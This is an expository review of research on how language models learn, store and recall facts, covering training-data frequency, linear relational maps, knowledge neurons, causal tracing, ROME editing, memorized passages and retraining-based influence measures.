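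*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that knowledge can transfer from other text. Liu, Wang and colleagues asked OLMo-7B, a model trained mostly on English, about the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages. In Spanish, it correctly answered 169 questions even though the Spanish names in each fact appeared together in fewer than 12 documents. They attribute such answers mainly to English text that states the same facts often. This transfer was limited and mostly confined to relations that involve named entities. A fact may therefore appear in training much more often than a count for one wording or language suggests.

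### How well counts predict recall

Because the developers of OLMo-7B released its training text and intermediate versions, Liu and colleagues could track how the relationship between frequency and recall changed during training. They counted the documents that contain both names in a fact. Across all 12 languages, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, reached 0.95 by step 30,000, and was 0.93 at step 400,000, after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Accuracy on the English questions rose to about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly changed afterwards.

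Frequency predicts whether a model knows a single fact less well than a correlation of 0.93 might suggest, because a probability of recall is an average over many facts and hides how much facts with the same count differ. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict single answers, using the cut-off in each language that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. In English the best cut-off was 108 documents, and the rule was right for 82% of the facts. Predicting success for every fact would have been right for about 80%. Most of the rule's errors were the roughly 200 facts above the cut-off that the model missed, while it recalled only seven below it. Cut-offs in other languages ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, so no general number of mentions ensures that a model will recall a fact.

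Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, tried to improve on joint counts. Two names may share many documents simply because both are common, so their measure also takes into account how often each name appears alone:

I(s, o) = P(s, o) · log(P(s, o) / (P(s)P(o)))

P(s, o) is the share of documents that contain both subject and object, and P(s) and P(o) are the shares that contain each one. The ratio is 1 if the names appear together only as often as chance would produce. Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of I, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and call the result MI. They then add the number of parameters Φ:

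SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log Φ)

The study tested 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters on 12,671 facts, using 20 phrasings of each question and 20 sampled answers per phrasing. For Pythia-12B, the logarithm of the joint count explained 60.2% of the variation in accuracy, MI explained 85.3%, and SMI explained 85.6%. Adjusting for model size could add little within a single model, because the exponent is the same for every fact. Among the rarest fifth of the facts, the joint count explained 4.7% of the variation and SMI explained 75.7%.

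These percentages are averages over groups of facts with similar scores. For a single question, the prediction was typically off by about 30 percentage points with the joint count and 27 with SMI. The measure is therefore much better at predicting a model's accuracy on a group of facts than at identifying which rare facts the model knows.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the importance of specific associations with the Hungarian sports club Csepel SC. The club and Budapest appear together in only 172 paragraphs, yet accuracy on the location of its headquarters was 65.5%. Ohio and Columbus share 1.2 million paragraphs, but accuracy on Ohio's capital was only 19.3%. Their formula does not explain this contrast, because it multiplies by the joint frequency, which is about 7,000 times higher for Ohio and Columbus, and the logarithm cannot offset that difference. A model could also guess Budapest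 from the club's Hungarian name. Similarly, it could guess from Liis Lemsalu's name that the singer is an Estonian citizen, which is their other example of a rare fact with high accuracy.

Accuracy also varied with how the question was phrased. For a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on birthplaces ranged from 18.6% to 28.2% across the 20 phrasings. This fits the theory that each wording gives the model a slightly different key, so a fact may seem weakly stored partly because the question was worded unusually.

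### Linear maps from subject to object

Bucket scores use only a model's answers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared frequency with the model's internal vectors. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", a model holds a vector **s** for Miles Davis at a middle layer, and at the last layer a vector **o** that produces "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. For some relations, however, one matrix W and one vector b give a good approximation for nearly every subject:

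**o** ≈ W**s** + b

To find W, they took eight examples of the relation and measured how each number in **o** responds to a small change in each number in **s**. These measurements form a matrix for each example, called the Jacobian, and W is the average of the eight matrices. To find the vector b, they subtracted the Jacobian times **s** from **o** for each example and averaged the results. The resulting map tends to underestimate how strongly **o** responds to **s**, so they multiplied W by a factor chosen for each relation.

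The main measure of a map was its causality score, which is how often editing a subject's vector with the map made the model give a chosen new answer. For example, one edit to the vector for Miles Davis was meant to make the model answer "guitar". In the OLMo models, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in training. Its correlations with the frequency of the subjects alone and the objects alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59.

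Causality scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average joint count passed roughly 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (six billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could also test earlier versions of the OLMo models, and found that it made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size.

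These thresholds apply to whole relations and are a poor guide to single facts. A model can use the same map for a capital with 50 mentions as for Paris and Warsaw, because the map belongs to the relation "capital of". A model can also recall facts without such a map. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for that relation was 44%, but OLMo-7B still named the right constellation for 84% of the stars after five worked examples.

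Merullo and colleagues then tried the reverse, estimating training frequencies from the model. They trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on the quality of the linear maps and the probabilities of the correct answers. Its estimates of how often an object such as "The Beatles" appeared in training were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, around 30 percentage points better than a predictor that used only the model's answers and their probabilities. A version trained on OLMo-7B was right for 65% of objects in GPT-J, compared with 31% for always guessing the average.

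Predicting frequency from the quality of a linear map worked less well for the joint count of subject and object, which is the better measure of a fact's frequency. A predictor trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo-7B estimated 68% of joint counts to within a factor of ten, compared with 67% for guessing the average. Individual estimates could also be far off. The predicted count for Princess Diana in GPT-J's training text was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094. The quality of a linear map therefore indicates something about how common a name was in training, but it is a poor guide to how often the text stated a particular fact.

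### Whether rare facts are absent or hard to retrieve

A low score in a rare bucket could mean that the weights do not hold the facts or that the questions fail to elicit them. Calderon and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate the two by comparing recall with and without the original Wikipedia passage. They collected eight answers to each question and counted it as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two tests with the passage, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions without it.

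By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. In all the leading models, as in Gemini-3-Pro, page views made much more difference to recall than to encoding. Smaller models lacked many of the facts. Among the Gemma3 models, the share not encoded fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

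Part of the contrast between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. Suppose a model passes each question about a popular fact with probability 0.95 and each question about a rare fact with probability 0.90. If the questions were independent, it would pass at least one of two for 99.8% of popular facts and 99.0% of rare ones, but all four for only 81% and 66%. A small difference in the strength of the memories would then look like a large difference in retrieval alone. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, and the passage gives far more help than a bare question, so the definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The passage, about 116 words on average, may also contain clues that let a model work out an answer it has not stored, although the facts were selected to prevent this.

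Letting the models think, which means generating intermediate text before they answer, gives better evidence that they store facts they cannot recall directly. In models built for this, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5 to 20% of those that were not encoded. For Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall of rare encoded facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. Thinking does not change the weights, and the facts needed no chain of reasoning, so the weights must already have held information about many of the answers. But a fact that a model missed on only one of four questions is also easier to recover than one it missed on every test, which may account for part of the difference between the two groups.

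For large models and facts from Wikipedia, then, much of the deficit on rare facts seems to arise in retrieval.

### When the prompt contradicts the stored fact

Researchers also test the strength of a memory by putting a false statement in the prompt. They might tell a model that the capital of Poland is London, then ask it for the capital of Poland. In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found that models were more likely to answer from memory about countries that appeared often in their training text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment with 31 models and 47,299 prompts about 218 countries.

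The study estimated how common each country's name is from general word-frequency lists, because the training text of many of the models is not public, and sorted the countries by frequency into ten equal groups. The frequency effect was clear in 17 of the 31 models, including most of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Ministral models. In each of the 17, the rank correlation between a country's frequency and the accuracy of answers from memory was at least 0.3, and accuracy was at least five percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the least common tenth. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

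Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models may have seen so much text that they store even rare countries well, or that the word lists may not match the models' training data. Their tests of different phrasings point to a simpler explanation. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 0.0% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 2.1%, so there was almost no recall for frequency to affect. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the country changed each time, the figures rose to 95.0% and 95.2%. Both models had therefore stored the capitals but followed the prompt when given the standard question. It would be more informative to compare frequency groups using a phrasing that gives more balanced results.

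A model may also follow a false statement in the prompt because it has not learned the fact. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly even when the prompt contained no false statement. Their acceptance of a false author therefore does not show whether a prompt can override a learned fact. Capitals are a better test, since all models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of them. But capitals cover only the common end of the frequency range, because even the least common country is far better known than most subjects in PopQA.

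### Why counts cannot locate a fact

Low recall in the rare buckets could result from very different arrangements in the weights. The model may store rare facts more weakly in the same matrices as common ones, store them in other layers, or store them just as strongly under keys that questions rarely match. Calderon and colleagues' results make the third possibility more plausible for large models, but they did not inspect any weights.

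Among the eight models of Christoph and colleagues, the small GPT-2, xLSTM and Mamba2 models had α values of 0.084, 0.086 and 0.087, so they benefited almost equally from repetition. GPT-2 uses attention and MLP layers, while the other two process text in quite different ways. The curve therefore depends little on where a model keeps its facts and cannot be used to identify which parts hold them.

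Linear maps describe the model's internals more directly, but they also don't show which weights store a fact. The matrix W describes the combined effect of all the layers between the subject's vector and the output, and it need not resemble any single weight matrix in the model. A relation with a high causality score could depend on one MLP layer or on small contributions from twenty.

Researchers also can't tell from counts alone why recall differs between buckets, because frequent facts tend to concern better-known subjects and to appear in more wordings. To isolate the effect of repetition, they need experiments in which they set each fact's frequency themselves. Finding the weights that hold a fact requires changing the model's activations or weights and observing which answers change.

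## Tracing and editing facts in particular layers and neurons

About two thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its MLP (feed-forward) layers, and most searches for stored facts have started there. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted these layers as a lookup in which each column of the first matrix, W₁, is a key for some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second, W₂, is a value that favours the tokens likely to come next. A key here is a set of weights, but in theories of associative memory it is the vector of a subject.

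To test this reading, they sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these openings and found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns mostly concerned wording. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key responded to passages about television shows.

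The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues compared the token each value promotes most with the token that followed the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and matched in at most 3.5% of cases in the upper ones. This is far above chance (0.0004%), but few values simply store the next token. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its values, so a layer's output usually depends on many values together.

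The experiment studied patterns in text rather than facts, and did not sort those patterns by frequency. Researchers still use the interpretation. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into more meaningful parts.

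### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the individual neurons behind a fact in BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks in sentences. A neuron here is one column of W₁ together with the corresponding row of W₂, and its activation is the number that scales that row. BERT has about 37,000 such neurons in its 12 layers.

They scored each neuron with integrated gradients. The method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value w̄ in small steps and adds up the effect on P, the probability of the correct answer:

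Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

An ordinary gradient measures only the effect of a very small change from the current activation, so it can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off. This formula changes only one neuron, so the score equals how much the answer's probability would fall if that neuron's activation were zero.

Neurons that handle grammar or particular words can also score highly. Dai and colleagues therefore scored the neurons for about nine phrasings of each fact and kept those that scored highly for most of the phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five, so this figure is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs. Most of the neurons were in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, so some of these neurons probably respond to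 the relation rather than to the fact.

When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average. When they doubled the neurons' activations, it rose by 31%. A 29% reduction would lower a probability of 0.80 to 0.57, so the correct answer would still rank first. They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer ranked first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. They compared results across relations but not across levels of popularity.

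Suppressing knowledge neurons had a larger effect in a later experiment on newer models. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) used questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice. Setting the neurons for both facts to zero made LLaMA3-8B fail on 92% of the questions it had previously answered, compared with 4% for random neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 64% and 26%. The questions covered only the 500 entities with the most page views, so the experiment did not test rare subjects.

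### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied the vectors inside GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Its method, causal tracing, corrupts the model's information about a fact's subject and then tests which internal vector can restore the answer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in. In a normal run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the researcher saves all the internal vectors. In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, and the probability falls to 0.001.

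The third run uses the same noise, but the researcher replaces the vector at one position and layer with the saved one and lets the later layers compute as usual. For example, if the probability of "Seattle" recovers to 0.40, the restored vector has an indirect effect of 0.40 − 0.001 = 0.399, which is 43% of the total effect (0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922). Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps where the missing information can be restored.

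Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is less surprising because the model produces its answer there.

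To check the role of the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored an early vector but kept the MLP outputs at that position damaged. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped recover the answer, so the early vectors affect the answer through the MLP layers that follow. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recognize the subject at its last token and add information about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

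Researchers often restore several adjacent layers together when tracing, and Hase and colleagues used five by default, so a peak indicates a region rather than a single layer. The peak also shows where the model's vectors carry the information for one prompt, but this does not by itself identify the weights that produced that information.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing the weights directly. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix W of one MLP layer as an associative memory. With vectors written as columns, it makes W return a new output v* for the subject's key k*:

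Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The correction needed is v* − Wk*, the new output minus the current one. The edit adds to W an outer product of this correction and an adjusted version of the key k*. The adjustment uses a matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, that describes which directions the layer's keys usually take. Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ shrinks its parts in heavily used directions, which reduces the edit's effect on other facts.

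Suppose the keys have two dimensions, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the new key is (1, 1). The subject's output receives the full correction. A fact with the key (1, 0), in the heavily used direction, receives 20% of it, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 80%. Without C, both would receive 50%.

Keys that seldom occur in the Wikipedia sample contribute little to C, so rare facts could be at greater risk from edits to other facts. Meng and colleagues did not test this.

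To obtain k*, they placed 50 short random texts, one at a time, before the subject's name and averaged the layer's activations at the name's last token. To find v*, they searched for an output that makes the model give the new answer while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible.

They tested the method on CounterFact, a set of about 22,000 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the false answer to the true one, and the last shows how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

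| Method | Edited statement | Rephrased statement | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

Meng and colleagues found that edits carried over best to rephrased statements when made at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. They took this to confirm that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers. But ROME generally changes entries throughout a weight matrix, so its success does not support the narrower idea that a fact is stored in a few neurons. Edits to knowledge neurons hardly carried over to rephrased statements.

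Edits also work in only one direction. Changing the city a model gives for the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's best-known landmark. The main results are averages over all subjects, with no comparison between popular and obscure ones.

### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information flows from the subject of a prompt to the model's answer. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. Because only attention moves information between positions, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen words across several adjacent layers and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

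Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

They then examined what the subject's vector contains before attention reads it. They decoded the vector as if it were the model's final output and checked how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. At the last token of the subject, the share approached 50% in the upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, for instance, the vector for Iron Man produced "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For the average of the subject's initial token vectors, the share was only 4%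 in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. By removing the outputs of MLP or attention layers, they found that the early MLP layers contributed most of this information.

In about 70% of predictions, upper attention layers extracted the answer from the enriched vector. Each attention layer is made up of parallel units called heads, and the weights of individual heads often encoded the link between the subject and its answer. Attention layers can therefore store facts as well as copy them from the MLP layers, so a fact can depend on both kinds of weights.

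Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and they did not compare subjects by popularity. The pathway suggests that a model could fail on the valve maker because its early layers add too little information about the company or because attention does not extract the chief executive's name. Calderon and colleagues found that large models encode many rare facts they cannot directly recall, which would fit a failure of extraction, but the study did not examine the models' layers.

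### Tracing does not predict where to edit

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is largest. Hase and colleagues tested this for 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there, measured by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was near zero.

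They also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME and a related method usually edit layers 4 to 9, and these edits worked even for the many facts whose tracing effect peaked in other layers.

This result may be partly because ROME works well at almost every layer. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation is probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, including rephrased prompts and effects on similar subjects, and for editing by fine-tuning.

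Hase and colleagues changed the task to resemble tracing more closely. They tried to erase the true answer, to strengthen it, and to make the model produce it even with noise added to the subject. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success, so the tracing result hardly helped to choose a layer, even for erasing a fact.

One reply, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that tracing shows where the model's vectors carry information about the answer, while a successful edit shows where a change can override it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at layer 5 may outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute. On this view, the tracing maps can be correct, but successful edits cannot confirm them.

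Another reply is that the result partly agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. Hase and colleagues found that edits also worked well outside that range. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that training happens to use some of them. This fits Nichani and colleagues' finding that extra weights in one layer can make up for fewer in another. Hase and colleagues' results cover short English prompts in two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and do not compare popular and obscure subjects.

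### Localized and distributed storage

Tracing results suggest that a fact is localized to a broad range of layers, but within a layer it may be spread over thousands of neurons that also serve other facts. Recent theory favours this distributed storage. Garcia and colleagues note that if MLPs stored facts in individual neurons, their capacity would grow more slowly with size than it does in language models. This argument concerns efficiency and does not measure where a trained model keeps a particular fact.

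Shared storage would also explain why edits interfere with one another. Garcia and colleagues tested editing methods on small transformers, using a score that rewards correct changes and penalizes damage to other facts. When they changed 10% of the facts, scores for earlier methods fell to as low as about 30%. Replacing the whole MLP layer with a new one built to store the revised set gave nearly perfect scores. This worked because the MLP in these models held all the facts, whereas in a large language model they may be spread over many layers.

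The case for a single location is even weaker for memorized passages. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) argues that a memorized paragraph, unlike a single fact, is not encoded at any one point in the network. Some earlier studies linked recitation to lower layers, but another reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers. *Guess or Recall?* attributes this conflict to different forms of memorization, which it analyses separately.

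### Memorized paragraphs and rare words

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) is one of the studies that pointed to lower layers. The researchers measured gradients and also tested the weights they identified. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model with public training text, and gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from that text. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages, which the researchers called memorized. For another 12,422, it reproduced at most the first 10 of those 50 tokens.

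They compared the gradients of 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized passages. The non-memorized ones had larger gradients overall, as expected for text that the model predicts less well. In the lower layers, however, they report larger gradients for the memorized passages. (The caption of the figure that plots these gradients gives the opposite direction, which appears to be a mistake.)

Stoehr and colleagues also changed the model's weights. They calculated which weights to change to most reduce recitation of the memorized passages while preserving the model's output on others, and trained only the top 0.1% for ten steps. This removed more of the memorized text, with less damage to the other passages, than training all the weights. Training a random 0.1% did not work. The selected weights are thus an effective place to intervene, but as with the ROME experiments, this does not show that the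 text is stored there.

The second attention head in layer 1 (counting from zero) stood out. It attended mainly to words that are rare in the training text, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe" in one passage. Such words can determine the whole continuation. In one passage, replacing the word "email" with a random token, about 20 tokens before the continuation began, reduced the number of correctly reproduced tokens by 45. On average, though, memorized passages were harder to disrupt than others. Another method, which copied activations between runs much as causal tracing does, identified other components, so the role of this head is not settled.

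"Rare" here describes words, not facts. A passage with an unusual name may still occur thousands of times in the training text, and the most frequent passage in this dataset occurred 40,382 times. Stoehr and colleagues compared memorized passages with non-memorized ones and did not compare common passages with rare ones. Their findings concern verbatim text and might apply to the valve maker's press release if 800 websites copied it, but they do not show that a model stores a rarely mentioned chief executive's name in its lower layers.

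### Rare and popular subjects

There is little evidence on whether rare facts are stored in different layers or neurons from common ones. None of the tracing and attribution experiments described here breaks down its main results by the popularity of the facts, and their designs tend to exclude rare facts. For example, Hase and colleagues and the 2023 study of the recall pathway kept only facts that the model answered correctly, and any rare facts that remained may include lucky guesses.

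A comparison across frequency buckets would also have to account for the lower starting probabilities of rare facts. If a model gives the valve maker's chief executive a probability of only 0.10, restoring a vector will rarely recover more than that. Rare facts would then show weak tracing effects in every layer, even if the model stored them in the same places as common facts. Dividing each effect by the total effect, as Hase and colleagues did, corrects for this, but the fractions are unreliable when the total is small.

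A few studies have compared edits to facts of differing popularity. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) relates the robustness of edits to three measures of popularity: the subject's monthly page views, its number of links in Wikidata, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and object. The paper calls the last measure co-occurrence, but it counts database links rather than passages of training text. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) counts how often training documents mention the subject and object together, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and treats facts below a threshold as rare.

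*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model, after an edit, changes the related facts it should change and keeps the ones it should keep. If an edit moved the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model should also place it in France. The paper also compares edits to popular subjects with edits to randomly chosen ones, most of them obscure.

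The same study notes that models often have not learned the facts about obscure subjects, which is a problem for all such comparisons. Editing a model's answer for the capital of Poland means overriding one that appeared many times in training, but there may be no stored answer to override for the valve maker's chief executive. That edit could therefore succeed easily without revealing where, or whether, the model had stored the original name. Deleting whole bands of directions from a weight matrix avoids this problem because it adds no new answer.

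## Measuring what a training example contributes: retraining and influence functions

Editing starts with a trained model. Researchers can also change the training text, retrain the model and see which answers differ.

The smallest such change leaves out one example. If S is the training set and z is one passage in it, the leave-one-out effect of z on an answer is

P(answer | trained on S) − P(answer | trained on S without z)

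Suppose a model gives the name of the valve maker's chief executive a probability of 0.30, and a model trained without the newspaper article gives it 0.12. The article's leave-one-out effect is then 0.18. When the "answer" is the text of z itself, the effect measures how much the model memorized z. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* calls this counterfactual memorization, and *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, calls it self-influence. Most other measures of memorization rise with the number of times a text occurs, so they mainly pick out familiar phrases, templates and public knowledge, which the counterfactual measure filters out.

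Measuring a small effect takes more than one pair of models, because training is partly random. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated a stretch of training from the same weights, with the same data in the same order, and got different results, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work over many processors. A reliable estimate therefore averages over several models trained with the example and several trained without it.

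Retraining separately for every example would take far too much compute. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained many models on random subsets of the data. If someone trains 1,000 models, each on a random half, every example is in the training data for about 500 of them and missing for the rest, so the same 1,000 models can be used to estimate every example's contribution.

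### Why one example matters most when it is rare

The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their medium LLaMA model gives an idea of how quickly the effect of one example shrinks as the number of examples grows. On that curve, the chance of recall is about 7 percentage points higher for a fact with one matching sentence than for a fact with none, but only about 0.005 points higher for a fact with 1,000 sentences than for one with 999. The effect shrinks because the model can still learn the fact from the remaining sentences. The curve compares different facts rather than one fact with sentences removed, so it can only suggest the size of the leave-one-out effect.

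In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner must memorize rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. His long-tail theory concerns classifiers, which assign labels to inputs. It assumes that the data include many rare kinds of example, as photographs and text do. When an atypical example appears only once, the learner cannot tell whether it is a mistake or the only example of a rare kind. Memorizing it usually does little harm if it is a mistake, and helps with later examples of the same kind if it is genuine.

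Facts that appear only once in training can affect overall accuracy. Suppose a training text contains a million statements, and each of 100,000 facts has a one-in-a-million chance of being the subject of any given statement. About 37,000 of these facts will appear exactly once. If later questions follow the same frequencies, those facts account for 3.7% of all questions, and a model that ignores facts it has seen only once will get nearly all of them wrong.

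The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on image classification, and later on language tasks, supported the theory. It also warns that memorizing can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), by its own account the first to test the theory on language tasks, measured memorization with influence functions. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of what it has seen.

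Facts about named entities fit the theory well because many of them follow no pattern. For example, a model can't learn who runs the valve maker from passages about other companies, no matter how many it trains on.

### Memorization measures that disagree about frequency

Whether a model memorizes frequent or rare text more depends on the definition of memorization. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) compared three definitions on strings from invented languages, whose fixed grammars generate each string with a known probability. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on these strings for many epochs (passes through the data). For each of three strings of decreasing frequency, they also trained a model on the same data with every copy of that string removed.

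Under the first definition, recollection, the model has memorized a string once its loss on the string falls below a fixed threshold, here 0.2. The loss fell below this threshold at epoch 6 for the most frequent string, epoch 10 for the next and epoch 12 for the rarest.

Counterfactual memorization of a string begins when a model's loss on it falls below the loss, at the same epoch, of a model trained without the string. Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a stricter version, contextual memorization, which begins when the loss falls below the lowest value the model trained without the string ever reached. For example, that model's loss on the string might fall to 0.5 as it learns the grammar, then climb to 0.9 as it starts to memorize other strings. A model trained on the string must get below 0.5 to memorize it contextually. If its loss is 0.2, its contextual memorization score is (0.5 −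 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6.

Under either of these definitions, the order reversed, and the model began memorizing the rarest string first. Frequent strings share more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model can predict them fairly well without having seen them, and memorization improves its predictions less. This order depended on the language and had at least one exception. When the model had learned the language best, it had memorized the most frequent tenth and the least frequent tenth of the strings about equally.

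This reversal has a different cause from the decline in leave-one-out effects. Ghosh and colleagues removed every copy of a string, whereas a leave-one-out test removes only one. Deleting one copy of the valve maker's press release from the 800 websites that carried it would change almost nothing, but deleting all 800 would probably leave the model unable to recite it. For facts that follow no pattern, deleting all mentions should matter at least as much for common facts as for rare ones, because the model can't learn these facts from the grammar of the language instead.

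### Retraining without the relevant passages

Retraining studies of facts therefore usually remove many passages at once. For example, Nadkarni and colleagues note that Kandpal and colleagues removed 30% of their training set to delete the joint mentions for a subset of their questions, then trained a new model from scratch.

Nadkarni and colleagues used a design that takes less compute. They took an early version of an OLMo 2 model, altered the next batch of its training data and repeated only that part of training. They replayed 500 training steps for the one-billion-parameter model and 150 for the seven-billion-parameter model. The facts came from ParaRel, a set of Wikidata triples with a template for each relation, and a model got a fact right if it ranked the correct object first among the candidates. They selected facts that the original model first got right at the end of a given batch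 and kept getting right for thousands of steps.

In one condition, they replaced all documents in the batch that contain both the subject and the object, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the selected facts fell but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a baseline that always gives the relation's most common object. In another condition, they replaced every document that mentions either name, 17% to 44% of the documents, and the model did not learn the selected facts at all. Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, so the loss was not a general effect of altering the data.

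Earlier batches may have contained joint mentions, so the first result does not establish that a model can learn a fact without them. The second result may arise because documents that name only the subject teach the model to recognize the name, which it needs in order to use a joint mention. Hundreds of steps without the name may also have caused the model to forget part of what it had learned. Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, moving joint mentions from the following batch into the current one. The model then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them.

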